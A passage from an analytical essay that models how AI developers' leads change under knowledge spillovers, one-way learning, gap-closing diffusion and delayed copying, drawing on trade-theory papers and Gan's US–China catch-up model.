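| 20% | 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
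| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Developers reach parity only if they have equal compute or the spillover share is 100%. At any lower share, the developer with more chips keeps some lead. In the 25% row, developers with equal compute have long since converged, but twice the research speed still gives a lead of 1.7 or 2.9.

Spillovers also change who wins when one developer has better software and the other has more chips. In the previous section's example, with $p = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a developer with half its rival's chips could stay ahead forever without spillovers if it started with more than 4 times the rival's software. With a spillover share of 3%, it has to start with 5.8 times the rival's software. Above about 3.7%, no head start is enough, because the leaked fraction of its discoveries keeps improving the rival's software until the rival's extra chips put it ahead.

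The result for software leads is therefore much more sensitive to spillovers than the result for compute leads. A leak of one discovery in 25 removes the permanent advantage of better software in this example, whereas a developer with twice the research speed keeps a lead of 1.5 even if half of all discoveries leak.

### How slowly the ratio moves

The resting ratios can take a very long time to reach. The natural clock for this is software growth itself, counted in e-folds (one e-fold is growth by a factor of about 2.72). Let the log gap be the natural logarithm of $q$, which for small leads is close to the percentage lead. With equal compute and a small lead, the log gap changes per e-fold by the proportion

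$$\frac{p(1 - \sigma)}{1 + \sigma} - 1$$

The fraction works like a reduced feedback exponent. With $p = 1.5$, a spillover share of 10% reduces the exponent to 1.23, so the log gap grows by 0.23 of its size per e-fold of software improvement and doubles when software improves 21-fold. A share of 40% reduces the exponent to 0.64, so the gap shrinks by 0.36 of its size per e-fold and halves each time software improves 7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, improve about threefold a year. At that pace, a lead would take nearly two years to halve with a 40% share.

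Larger leads also grow slowly. With a spillover share of 10%, a developer that starts 1.5 times ahead is 2 times ahead once the follower's software has improved 12-fold. It is 3 times ahead after a 160-fold improvement, 4 times after 1,100-fold and 5 times after 12,000-fold. Software may reach its own limits before the lead gets close to its ceiling of 6.

The clock-time lead behaves very differently. In the table, $p = 1.5$, both developers have the same constant compute, and the leader starts ahead by a factor of 1.10 and by three months.

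| Spillover share | Ratio after follower improves 10-fold | Ratio after 100-fold | Clock-time lead after 10-fold | Clock-time lead after 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.37 | 3.50 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.9 months | 0.3 months |
| 40% | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.4 months | 2 days |

Without spillovers the clock-time lead stays at three months, as in the previous section. With any positive spillover share it shrinks, even in the 10% row, where the ratio is growing. This is because the follower benefits from the leader's discoveries as well as from accelerating progress. For small leads and equal compute, the clock-time lead shrinks by a fraction $2\sigma p/(1 + \sigma)$ per e-fold.

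For the same reason, the two developers reach blow-up together, whereas without spillovers they would reach it three months apart. Even with a share of 1%, the follower's software stays at least about a hundredth of the leader's, so it becomes infinite on the same date. In practice neither level becomes infinite, but the last months before a very fast phase would look quite different to the two developers. If the ratio has settled at 6, the follower is about six months behind when blow-up is ten months away and about 18 days behind when it is one month away.

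Sharing also speeds up both developers. If two equal developers have a spillover share of 40%, each progresses 1.4 times as fast as it would alone. But this doesn't change $p$. In this form, spillovers can't turn slowing progress into self-sustaining acceleration, though they can in Burtsev's model.

### A shrinking lead doesn't prove large spillovers

A rival may catch up because it learns from the leader or because it is working on easier problems. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same reduced exponent. Near parity, for a given amount of software growth, two developers with $p = 1.5$ and a spillover share of 40% converge as quickly as two with $p = 0.64$ and no spillovers.

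*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* models convergence without spillovers. Each developer's capability depends only on its own accumulated investment. All gaps eventually close if the extra capability from another unit of investment falls to zero over time and developers keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. Data from LM Arena, a leaderboard where users compare the answers of two models, are consistent with this. The gap in points between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. But spillovers could also have narrowed these gaps, and the paper doesn't claim to have found the cause.

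*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) also reaches parity through diminishing returns. Its simulated AI firms start from very unequal positions and converge as long as the catch-up effect of diminishing returns outweighs the leader's data advantage. In this model, the further behind a firm is, the faster its AI capital loses value, which works against spillovers. The leader's progress therefore hurts the follower commercially, whereas in the two-developer equations it can only help. In one simulation, a laggard triples the share of revenue it spends on research for four periods and wins back only part of its lost market.

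### What the simple form leaves out

The equations assume that discoveries reach the rival instantly. With a diffusion lag, the follower receives only old discoveries, which are small compared with new ones when progress is fast. Gan goes further and assumes that diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month, so the speed of copying doesn't rise with the speed of discovery. The equations also assume that the developers learn equally from each other, although a leader may have little to learn from a follower.

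The models also assume that the two developers never discover the same thing. Suppose each finds 100 improvements, 60 of which the other finds as well. A developer that learns of 40% of its rival's discoveries, duplicates included, then gains only 16 it didn't already have, so the effective share is 16%. With $p = 1.5$, a small lead shrinks at a share of 40% but grows at 16%. Estimating $\sigma$ from how many papers or techniques pass from one company to another would therefore overstate it.

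The follower also has to be able to use what it learns, and some discoveries only help at a scale it can't reach. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that is right, a follower with far fewer chips gains less from the same discovery. Its spillover share would fall as the compute gap grows, and the unequal-compute table would understate the lead.

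Spillovers may also change how much research the developers do, which the equations hold fixed. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm knows that part of its research will lower its competitor's costs. Their solution implies that firms choosing their research budgets separately do less research as the spillover share rises. Firms choosing their budgets together do more as the share rises, and above a share of one half they do more than they would separately. An AI leader that expected its discoveries to leak might spend less on research or more on secrecy, and either would change the lead.

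The most important assumption is that the follower receives a share of the leader's gain in absolute units of software. Suppose the leader is at level 4, the follower is at 1, and a month's discoveries raise the leader by 10%, to 4.4. With a share of 10%, the follower gains 0.04, which is 4% of its own level. The further behind the follower is, the larger its percentage gain from the same discoveries, and this creates the ceiling on the lead. With a 10% share, the leader's discoveries raise both levels by the same percentage when the leader's level is 10 times the follower's.

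But many improvements to software are percentages to begin with. A trick that makes training 10% cheaper for the leader may make it 10% cheaper for the follower, however far behind it is. If the follower learns one in ten such tricks, it gains about 1%, not 4%. The equations then become

$$\frac{1}{S_L}\frac{dS_L}{dt} = g_L + \sigma g_F, \qquad \frac{1}{S_F}\frac{dS_F}{dt} = g_F + \sigma g_L$$

where $g_L$ and $g_F$ are the growth rates that each developer would have from its own research. Subtracting one from the other shows that the log gap grows at $(1 - \sigma)(g_L - g_F)$. Spillovers slow the change in the ratio but never reverse it. With equal compute and $p$ above 1, the lead grows at any share below 100%, and there is neither a critical share nor a ceiling. With $p = 0.5$ and $k^{\lambda} = 2$, the lead settles at 4 whatever the share.

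What leaks determines which version is closer to the truth. A follower that copies a new architecture or steals the leader's whole codebase can skip the intermediate steps and jump towards the leader's level, which is closer to the absolute version. A follower that picks up individual tricks from papers and new employees improves by a percentage, which is closer to the percentage version. With equal compute and a positive share, a small clock-time lead always shrinks in the absolute version. In the percentage version it shrinks only if $p$ is above 1, by $2\sigma(p - 1)/(1 + \sigma)$ of its size per e-fold. With $p = 1.5$ and a share of 10%, the lead shrinks by 9% per e-fold in the percentage version and 27% in the absolute version. In the percentage version, the lead stays constant at $p = 1$ and grows when $p$ is below 1, because the leader then gains more from the follower, in percentage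 terms, than the follower gains from the leader.

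## Does it matter who learns from whom?

The equations so far give each developer the same share of the other's discoveries. That fits two developers who explore different ideas. But if both make the same discoveries in the same order, the leader made the follower's latest discovery months ago, so only the follower learns from the other. As in the last section, results without a named source are new algebra and arithmetic. They use the absolute version of a spillover, not the percentage version.

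### Only the follower learns

Dropping the leader's gain from the follower leaves

$$\frac{dS_L}{dt} = I_L, \qquad \frac{dS_F}{dt} = I_F + \sigma I_L$$

With equal compute, the leader discovers $q^{\,p}$ units for each unit the follower discovers. It therefore gains $q^{\,p}/(1 + \sigma q^{\,p})$ units for each unit the follower gains, and the ratio lead grows if this is more than $q$. Rearranged, the condition is

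$$\sigma < \frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{q^{\,p}}$$

For $p$ above 1, the right-hand side is zero at $q = 1$, rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. So at any positive share, very small and very large leads shrink, and leads in between can grow only if the share is below the peak.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $q = p^{1/(p-1)}$. With $p = 1.5$ that is a lead of 2.25, and the critical share is

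$$\sigma^{*} = \frac{1}{2.25} - \frac{1}{2.25^{1.5}} = \frac{12}{27} - \frac{8}{27} = \frac{4}{27} \approx 15\%$$

At that point the leader discovers 3.375 units for each unit the follower discovers. The follower receives 4/27 of the leader's units, or 0.5, and gains 1.5 in total. Since 3.375 divided by 1.5 is 2.25, the ratio just holds. At any higher share every lead closes, whereas under the two-way equations leads can grow at shares up to 20%.

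At a share of 10%, the lead holds steady at two values, about 1.33 and about 5.9. With a lead of 1.33, the leader discovers 1.53 units for each unit the follower discovers, and the follower gains 1.153 units in total, so the ratio of their gains is also 1.33. With a lead of 5.9, the leader discovers 14.3 units and the follower gains 2.43, so the ratio is 5.9. A lead below 1.33 closes, and a lead above it moves towards 5.9.

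| Spillover share ($p = 1.5$, equal compute) | Only the follower learns: leads below this close | Only the follower learns: larger leads settle at | Both learn: every lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.12 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 10% | 1.33 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 14% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 15% | All close | – | 3.0 |
| 20% | All close | – | 1 |

Large leads end up almost the same size in both versions, because a leader far ahead would learn little from the follower. Small leads end up different, because two nearly equal developers discover about the same amount, but the follower gets an extra 10% from the leader and the leader gets nothing back. The leader needs a head start big enough for its better software to make up the difference.

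The outcome therefore depends on the initial lead. A developer that starts 1.2 times ahead loses its whole lead by the time the follower's software has improved about 26-fold. In the two-way version, the same lead would have grown to about 1.5 by then. A pause can also turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. A leader 1.4 times ahead would normally extend its lead, but if it pauses and slips to 1.3, its lead keeps shrinking until it is gone, even after it resumes at full speed.

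Extra compute also protects a lead less well when only the developer behind learns. If one developer does research twice as fast as the other would at the same software level, it keeps some lead in the two-way version at any share below 100%. With one-way learning, a share of 50% is enough for parity. At that share, when the two are level, the faster developer discovers 2 units, while the slower one discovers 1 and receives half of the faster one's 2, so both gain 2.

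The critical initial lead rests on a questionable assumption, though. A follower that is almost level still receives the full 10% of the leader's discoveries, even though there is hardly anything left for it to copy. Suppose instead that the share it receives is $\sigma(1 - 1/q)$, which fades to zero as the gap closes. With $p = 1.5$ and equal compute, small leads then grow at any $\sigma$ below 50%, and at 10% every lead settles at about 7.3. So the threshold of 1.33 is realistic only if a developer a few days behind still saves research by copying. (Models in which copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap also let it fade near parity.)

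### Research that draws on a pool

Another way to write a spillover is to let each developer's research draw on a pool of knowledge. Let $A_L$ and $A_F$ be what the leader and the follower have discovered themselves. Each can use all of its own discoveries and a share $\sigma$ of its rival's:

$$S_L = A_L + \sigma A_F, \qquad S_F = A_F + \sigma A_L$$

Usable knowledge determines how fast each developer makes new discoveries:

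$$\frac{dA_L}{dt} = C_L^{\lambda} S_L^{\,p} = I_L, \qquad \frac{dA_F}{dt} = C_F^{\lambda} S_F^{\,p} = I_F$$

Differentiating the first pair of equations and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{dS_L}{dt} = I_L + \sigma I_F, \qquad \frac{dS_F}{dt} = I_F + \sigma I_L$$

The pool model has the same equations as the two-way model, so the critical share is still $(p-1)/(p+1)$, or 20% at $p = 1.5$. Kokotajlo's toy model, which has public and private ideas, is also a pool model.

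The equivalence holds for usable knowledge but not for each developer's own discoveries. At a share of 10% and $p = 1.5$, the leader's usable knowledge settles at 6 times the follower's, but the leader has made about 15 times as many discoveries. Counting discoveries would therefore give a lead more than twice as large as the lead in usable knowledge, which drives each developer's research.

The equivalence also fails if the share changes. Suppose the leader has made 100 discoveries and the follower 50, and the share rises from 10% to 30%. In the pool version, the higher share also applies to old discoveries, so usable knowledge jumps from 105 and 60 to 115 and 80, and the ratio immediately falls from 1.75 to 1.44. If the share applies only to new discoveries, the ratio starts at 1.75 and changes only as research continues. Stealing a rival's codebase is closer to the pool version, while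 hiring someone who follows the rival's new work is closer to the version where the share applies only to new discoveries.

### What trade theory proves about lasting leads

Around 1990, trade economists asked whether a country that starts ahead in research stays ahead. Their answers depended largely on whether knowledge crosses borders.

Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Comparative Advantage and Long-Run Growth*, started by assuming that knowledge spreads everywhere at once. Two countries invent new products, and every invention makes later inventions cheaper in both. This is the pool with a share of 100%. A country that has invented more therefore gets no research advantage. In the steady state where both countries do research, they grow at the same rate.

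Equal growth rates don't imply equal levels. In the simplest version of the model in Grossman and Helpman's 1994 survey, each country's share of the world's inventions ends up matching its share of the world's labour, whatever its starting position. Similarly, in the two-developer pool with a 100% spillover share, both developers have the same usable knowledge, but the leader's own discoveries settle at $k^{\lambda}$ times the follower's.

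*Hystersis in the Trade Pattern* (Grossman and Helpman, 1990) models the opposite case, in which no knowledge crosses the border between two countries of equal size that differ only in their past research. An invention takes half as much labour in a country that has already invented twice as many products. This corresponds to $p = 1$, where a ratio lead between developers with equal, fixed research input would stay constant. In the paper's model, however, investors choose where research happens, so research input need not be equal or fixed.

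If wages are the same in both countries, a new product earns the same profit wherever its inventor lives, but inventing it is cheaper in the country with more experience. Investors therefore fund research only there. That country's stock of knowledge grows while the other's doesn't, so the cost advantage widens.

The two authors also show that the country behind can't catch up when wages differ. The steady state in which both countries innovate equally is unstable, so any small difference leads away from it. Devereux and Lapham's *The Stability of Economics Integration and Endogenous Growth* reaches a similar result in another two-country model, where opening trade without knowledge flows almost always ends with one country doing all the research.

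The result in the 1990 paper holds only if the countries are of equal size and get no help from government. A large enough country can overcome a late start, and a temporary research subsidy can reverse the outcome if it lasts until the lagging country has caught up. A permanent lead in research doesn't always make the other country poorer. As long as wages stay equal, people in both countries do equally well, because they can buy the same products and own shares in the same firms. That argument depends on open trade and investment, and it would do little to reassure a government worried about a rival's military lead.

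Feenstra (1990), in *Trade and Uneven Growth*, models two countries of different sizes. Each again learns only from its own research, and without trade the larger one innovates faster because it has more labour. Opening trade gives inventors in both countries a bigger market and more competitors. For the smaller country, the competition grows faster than its own range of products, and its share of world spending keeps falling. Its rate of innovation is permanently lower than it would have been without trade, and research there may stop. The larger country innovates faster for a while and then returns to its old rate. Unless the countries are identical, no path exists on which both grow at the same rate.

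In many earlier growth models, trade makes countries' growth rates converge. Feenstra's *Trade and uneven growth* (1996) argues that this result depends on assuming that knowledge spreads along with trade. If countries trade goods but knowledge doesn't spread between them, their growth rates can diverge.

The outcome under partial spillovers is less clear. In the 1989 paper, Grossman and Helpman also let knowledge spread faster within a country than between countries, and note that a large difference in speed may leave one country doing all the research. From this, Feenstra suggests that growth might stay uneven even if a little knowledge crosses the border.

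The two-developer equations give a different answer if each side's research input stays fixed. If $p = 1$ and the leader does research twice as fast as the follower would at the same level, its ratio lead grows without limit when there are no spillovers. With a spillover share of 1%, the lead settles at 50, and both then grow at the same rate. With spillovers, their growth rates could differ permanently only if the follower kept cutting its research towards zero. That can happen in the trade models because labour moves to other industries. An AI company that loses its investors might also cut its research this way, but a government that considers AI vital to its security probably wouldn't.

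*Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (Gaspar and Osawa, 2025) models researchers who choose between two regions. If most spillovers stay within a region, freer trade concentrates researchers and firms in one of them. If most spillovers cross between regions, activity may concentrate at first and then spread out again, because firms in the smaller region can learn from the larger one while avoiding its crowded research sector. The model includes a separate process that evens out the regions' average technology, so it explains where research happens better than how long a technological lead lasts.

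### Using a discovery and building on it

All of these two-developer equations treat a copied discovery as equally useful for making products and for making further discoveries. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) separates the two uses. It fits a growth model to innovation, output and population in 63 countries from 1500 to 1999, and estimates how long foreign ideas take to reach a country's producers and its innovators. The delays for innovators tend to be longer. Delays for producers explain nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person by 1900, while delays for innovators explain about half of the variation in innovation in the twentieth century.

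These are estimates for countries over centuries, based on innovations that have a Wikipedia article, so the numbers don't carry over to AI companies, but the distinction might. A follower could nearly match a leader's product by imitating its outputs, yet remain far behind in research because it hadn't learned how the leader trained it. A single spillover share would not show this difference.

### What to check in a model of a lead

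A model's conclusions about a lead depend partly on whether the leader also learns from the follower. In Gan's model only the country behind gains from diffusion, while in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's both firms learn. This difference also affects the case for openness, because two developers that learn from each other both speed up, but if only the follower learns, the leader gives away part of its advantage without progressing any faster.

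It also matters whether the rival's discoveries are new to the developer that receives them. A follower with fewer chips may find ways to save compute that the leader had no reason to look for, and the leader can then learn even from a weaker rival.

Most pairs of developers probably fall somewhere between equal learning and one-way learning. Suppose the follower gains 10% of the leader's discoveries and the leader gains 5% of the follower's, with equal compute and $p = 1.5$. The critical initial lead falls from 1.33 under one-way learning to about 1.18. It disappears only when the leader learns as large a share as the follower does.

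## What if knowledge spreads at a fixed speed or after a delay?

In the equations so far, a share of each discovery reaches the rival immediately. If the leader starts to discover ten times as much, the rival receives ten times as much from it in the same month. Real copying may not keep up, because engineers need time to reproduce a method, and some methods only become visible when the leader releases a product.

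Economists usually model slower copying by assuming either that it closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month or that each discovery arrives after a fixed delay. Results without a named source are new algebra and arithmetic.

### Copying that closes part of the gap each month

Let $\delta$ (delta), the diffusion rate, be the fraction of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, with the gap measured as the log gap, $\ln q$. Then

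$$\frac{d \ln q}{dt} = g_L - g_F - \delta \ln q$$

where $g_L$ and $g_F$ are the growth rates that the two developers get from their own research. With equal compute, the leader's own growth rate is $q^{\,p-1}$ times the follower's. For a small lead, the difference between the rates is therefore about $(p-1) \times g \times \ln q$, where $g$ is the growth rate of software at that point. This gives

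$$\frac{d \ln q}{dt} \approx \left[(p-1)\,g - \delta\right] \ln q$$

A small lead grows if $(p-1)\,g$ is larger than $\delta$ and shrinks if it is smaller.

Suppose the leader is 10% ahead, $p = 1.5$ and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. If software grows by 10% a month, the leader's research adds about half a percentage point to the lead each month and copying removes about one point, so the lead shrinks. If software grows by 30% a month, research adds about 1.4 points while copying still removes about one, so the lead grows.

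Since $g$ is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, this condition means that a small lead grows once software doubles in less than $0.69 \times (p-1)/\delta$ months.

| Returns to research ($\lambda = 1$) | $\delta$ = 5% a month | $\delta$ = 10% a month | $\delta$ = 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1.2$ ($p = 1.17$) | 2.3 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| $r = 1.5$ ($p = 1.33$) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
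| $r = 2$ ($p = 1.5$) | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| No diminishing returns ($p = 2$) | 13.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

When knowledge spreads at a fixed speed or after a delay, the pace of progress determines whether a lead shrinks or grows, unlike in the model with an instant spillover share. The same two developers can converge for a year and then move apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite a threefold annual gain in pretraining, or one doubling every 7.6 months, which is too slow for a lead to grow in any row of the table when $\delta = 10\%$.

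The next table shows how a small lead changes during such a reversal. AI does all the research, $p = 1.5$, $\delta = 10\%$ a month, and both developers have the same constant compute. Software initially doubles every six months and would reach infinity after about 17 months.

| Month | Software's doubling time | Log gap (start = 100) | Clock-time lead (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 100 | 100 |
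| 7 | 3.6 months | 83 | 50 |
| 12 | 1.8 months | 98 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.8 months | 167 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.5 months | 266 | 20 |

The clock-time lead in the last column is the log gap divided by the growth rate. Feedback raises both by the same proportion, so only copying changes the clock-time lead. When that lead is small, it shrinks by $\delta$ each month whatever $p$ is. At 10% a month, it halves about every seven months. Someone watching only the ratio would conclude in month 16 that the leader was pulling away, even though its lead in months had shrunk by four-fifths.

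### Can a follower fall behind for good?

The idea that copying closes part of a gap comes from *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), which sought to explain why educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier than others. The paper distinguishes the technology in use from the "theoretical" level that would prevail if every discovery spread instantly. The theoretical level grows at a constant rate set outside the model. Each period, the technology in use closes a fraction of the gap between the two levels, and that fraction rises with education.

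In the long run, the technology in use grows as fast as the theoretical frontier, however poorly educated the adopters are. Education determines only how far behind they stay. The gap, as a proportion of the technology in use, settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by the fraction of the gap that adopters close each period, so a faster frontier means a wider gap. If adopters close 10% of the gap a month and the frontier grows by 5% a month, the frontier settles at 1.5 times their level. If it grows by 20% a month, it settles at 3 times their level.

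*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests almost the same law for a country that builds no AI infrastructure of its own and whose firms use foreign AI models.

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) shows that whether a follower always keeps pace depends on how the boost from copying changes with the size of the gap. It compares two versions of a model in which each country both innovates and copies. In Nelson and Phelps's version, copying adds $c\,(q-1)$ to the follower's growth rate, where $c$ is the speed of copying, so the boost grows without limit as the follower falls further behind. In the logistic version, copying adds $c\,(1 - 1/q)$, which can never exceed $c$, because a follower that is far behind has trouble using the leader's technology. In this version, if the leader's own innovation is faster than the follower's by more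 than $c$, the follower keeps falling further behind forever.

The log-gap equation above lies between the two. The table shows where the ratio settles if copying runs at 10% a month and the leader's research gives it a constant growth advantage.

| Leader's extra growth from its own research | Nelson and Phelps | Log gap | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a month | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 points a month | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
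| 12 points a month | 2.2 | 3.3 | No limit |

Near parity the three versions are almost identical, so data on close rivals could hardly tell them apart.

The difference grows when better software also speeds up research. Suppose two developers have equal compute, $p = 1.5$ and copying at 10% a month, and the follower's own research would double its software in six months. In Nelson and Phelps's version, every lead shrinks. In the log-gap version a lead shrinks only if it is below about 7.6, and in the logistic version only if it is below about 2.1. Above those thresholds the lead grows because the leader's research adds to it faster than copying reduces it, and the thresholds fall as progress accelerates.

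Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates for countries between 1960 and 1995 support the logistic version. In an earlier draft with data on 84 countries, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) estimated that a country needed an average of at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. They identified 27 countries below that threshold. Over the next 35 years, productivity in 22 of the 27 grew more slowly than in the United States. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Benhabib and Spiegel note that the count of 22 is not a formal test of the model.

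These results concern whole economies and schooling, so the threshold itself doesn't apply to AI companies. The threshold exists because a follower needs some capacity of its own to use a distant leader's methods, and the same might be true of AI developers. That capacity could be enough chips to run the leader's training methods, or staff who can reproduce them.

### Gan's leading and following countries

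Gan puts fixed-rate copying at the centre of a model of AI competition. His capability index, $X$, runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers that distance in 18 months. The follower's progress is

$$\frac{dX_F}{dt} = a\,e^{\gamma t} \times 10^{X_F} + \delta\,(X_L - X_F)$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It grows with the follower's research capacity, which doubles every twelve months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the length of the index. The second term is copying, which stops if the follower overtakes the leader. Research productivity is $10^X$, so if software means research productivity, the index is the logarithm of software, and closing 10% of the index gap also closes 10% of the log gap.

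At the start, the leader gains 0.0123 index points a month. The follower gains 0.0076, of which 0.0014 comes from its own research and 0.0062 from copying.

Copying fades as the follower closes in on a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed $a$, and the gap at the moment of the halt is $G$, it needs

$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

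months to catch up. The raw lead, by contrast, is $G/(a + \delta G)$, the time the follower would need if it kept its initial speed. The catch-up time is always the longer of the two, and the difference increases with the share of progress that comes from copying.

For example, suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its initial progress from copying. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has closed 69% of the gap. The remaining 31% takes another six months because the follower has much less left to copy.

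If the leader slows to a speed $v$ without stopping, the gap settles at $(v - a)/\delta$, so the leader stays ahead as long as $v$ is above $a$. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, so the leader could cut research to 0.86% of its compute and still stay ahead. But the lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving no time to respond to a surprise.

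The numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. It estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models ("distilling" them) and from using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group presents both figures as its own judgment, without supporting measurements.

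Gan chooses $a$ and $\delta$ to match a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, which implies that copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month. This figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment restated as a rate, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgment. Gan notes that the copying share is derived from the model and not measured directly. He also assumes the 18-month period, the growth of compute, the tenfold rise in productivity and the law of copying itself.

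The rate at which copying closes the gap is sensitive to the assumed lead. With a twelve-month catch-up time, the constant-speed formula implies a rate of 24% a month for a 4-month lead, 13% for a 6-month lead and 7% for an 8-month lead. (Gan's full model gives 10.6% rather than 13% because the follower's own research accelerates in that model.) With $p = 1.5$ and equal compute, a small lead would begin to grow at a software doubling time of 1.5 months if the assumed lead is 4 months, and 4.8 months if it is 8 months. The length of the takeoff has little effect. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and refits the model, the rate rises only from 10.6% to 11.2%.

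He doesn't report how the lead changes if both countries race at full speed. Solving his equations numerically with his values, the lead grows in research productivity but shrinks in calendar time. The leader's research productivity starts at 1.14 times the follower's and reaches about 1.5 times after a year and 4.4 times when the leader finishes at 18 months. Over the same period, the follower's lag falls from 6 months to about 4.9. The productivity ratio grows partly because the leader has much more compute. A rival with the same compute as the leader and the same copying rate would narrow a small gap for most of the first year, and the gap would grow only once research productivity doubled faster than every 6.5 months.

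Gan also compares ways to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the copying rate adds about 2.9 months to the original twelve months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. He treats the first as a stand-in for better security around algorithms and the other two as stand-ins for hardware restrictions. He doesn't model the cost of any of these measures.

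The copying rate matters most in his analysis of a treaty. Two countries agree to a 36-month pause and pay for inspections to deter secret research. Deterrence gets more expensive as countries have less time to respond to a secret advance, and growing stocks of chips shorten that time every month. In his main example, where copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. If copying supplies 41%, with the same six-month lag, that point comes at month 2.5. If it supplies none, the agreement fails from the start, because a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. These dates depend on invented payoffs.

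One piece of evidence, though weak, counts against the copying term. If developers close part of the gap to a rival by copying, a stronger rival should predict a stronger next model, given how good the developer's previous model was. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* tests this across categories of ability and finds no such effect. The coefficient on the rival's strength is −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116. But the test removes whatever all developers gained in the same quarter, which would include techniques that spread quickly through the field. It also uses released models' scores, which can hide differences in the efficiency of the software behind them.

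### Copying everything after a delay

A fixed copying rate already implies a typical delay. If the follower did no research and the leader grew steadily at rate $g$, the log gap would settle at $g/\delta$. The leader takes $1/\delta$ months to grow by that amount, so a follower that closes 10% of the gap a month ($\delta = 0.1$) would trail by ten months, however fast the leader grows.

Nelson and Phelps also wrote down the delay directly. In their simpler model, the technology in use today is the theoretical level of some years ago, and education shortens the wait. For two AI developers, the equivalent is a follower that copies everything the leader does after $\tau$ months:

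$$S_F(t) = S_L(t - \tau)$$

If software doubles every $D$ months and discoveries reach the rival after $\tau$ months, the leader is $2^{\tau/D}$ times ahead. With a six-month delay, the leader is 2 times ahead if software doubles every six months, 8 times ahead if it doubles every two months and 64 times ahead if it doubles every month, although its lead in time is six months in all three cases. A leader can therefore become many times better than a rival that copies all its discoveries.

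The formula assumes that software has doubled at the same pace throughout the delay. If progress is speeding up, the formula overstates the lead, because the leader's software was growing more slowly earlier in the delay. The table compares the formula with the exact ratio for a six-month delay and $p = 1.5$, when AI does the research on constant compute.

| Time until the leader's blow-up | Leader's doubling time | Exact ratio lead | $2^{\tau/D}$ |
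|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6.2 months | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 2.1 months | 4 | 7.4 |
| 3 months | 1.0 months | 9 | 55 |
| 1 month | 0.3 months | 49 | About 160,000 |

Late in a takeoff, an estimate of the lead based on the current doubling time and a measured lag can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude, though the lead is large either way.

The leader controls part of the delay, since rivals can't study a model that nobody outside the company has seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that could agree to slow down together. A firm's internal progress earns money and becomes visible to others only after a deployment lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. In the pure-delay formula, the hidden lead grows exponentially with the delay, so at a doubling time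 of two months, each additional two months of secrecy doubles it.

Nelson and Phelps were dissatisfied with the fixed delay because it doesn't depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. A follower 64 times behind has far more to gain from copying quickly than one twice behind, and would presumably try harder. A later section discusses whether delays between AI developers would shorten as research speeds up.

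### A share that arrives late

Most real spillovers are probably both partial and late. Each developer then gains its own discoveries plus a share $\sigma$ of what its rival discovered $\tau$ months ago:

$$\frac{dS_L}{dt} = I_L(t) + \sigma I_F(t - \tau), \qquad \frac{dS_F}{dt} = I_F(t) + \sigma I_L(t - \tau)$$

Suppose the leader discovers 100 units of software this month and its monthly discoveries double every six months. Six months ago it discovered 50 units. A follower that gets half of those receives 25 units now, which is 25% of the leader's current output. In general, the effective share is about

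$$\sigma_{\text{eff}} \approx \sigma \times 2^{-\tau/D}$$

where $D$ is now the doubling time of the flow of discoveries. This approximation again treats growth as steady over the delay.

The effective share can replace $\sigma$ in the earlier results. At $p = 1.5$ and equal compute, a small lead grows if the share is below the critical value of 20%. The table uses a share of 50% and a delay of six months.

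| Doubling time of discoveries | Effective share | Ratio lead settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35% | 1 |
| 6 months | 25% | 1 |
| 4 months | 18% | 2.0 |
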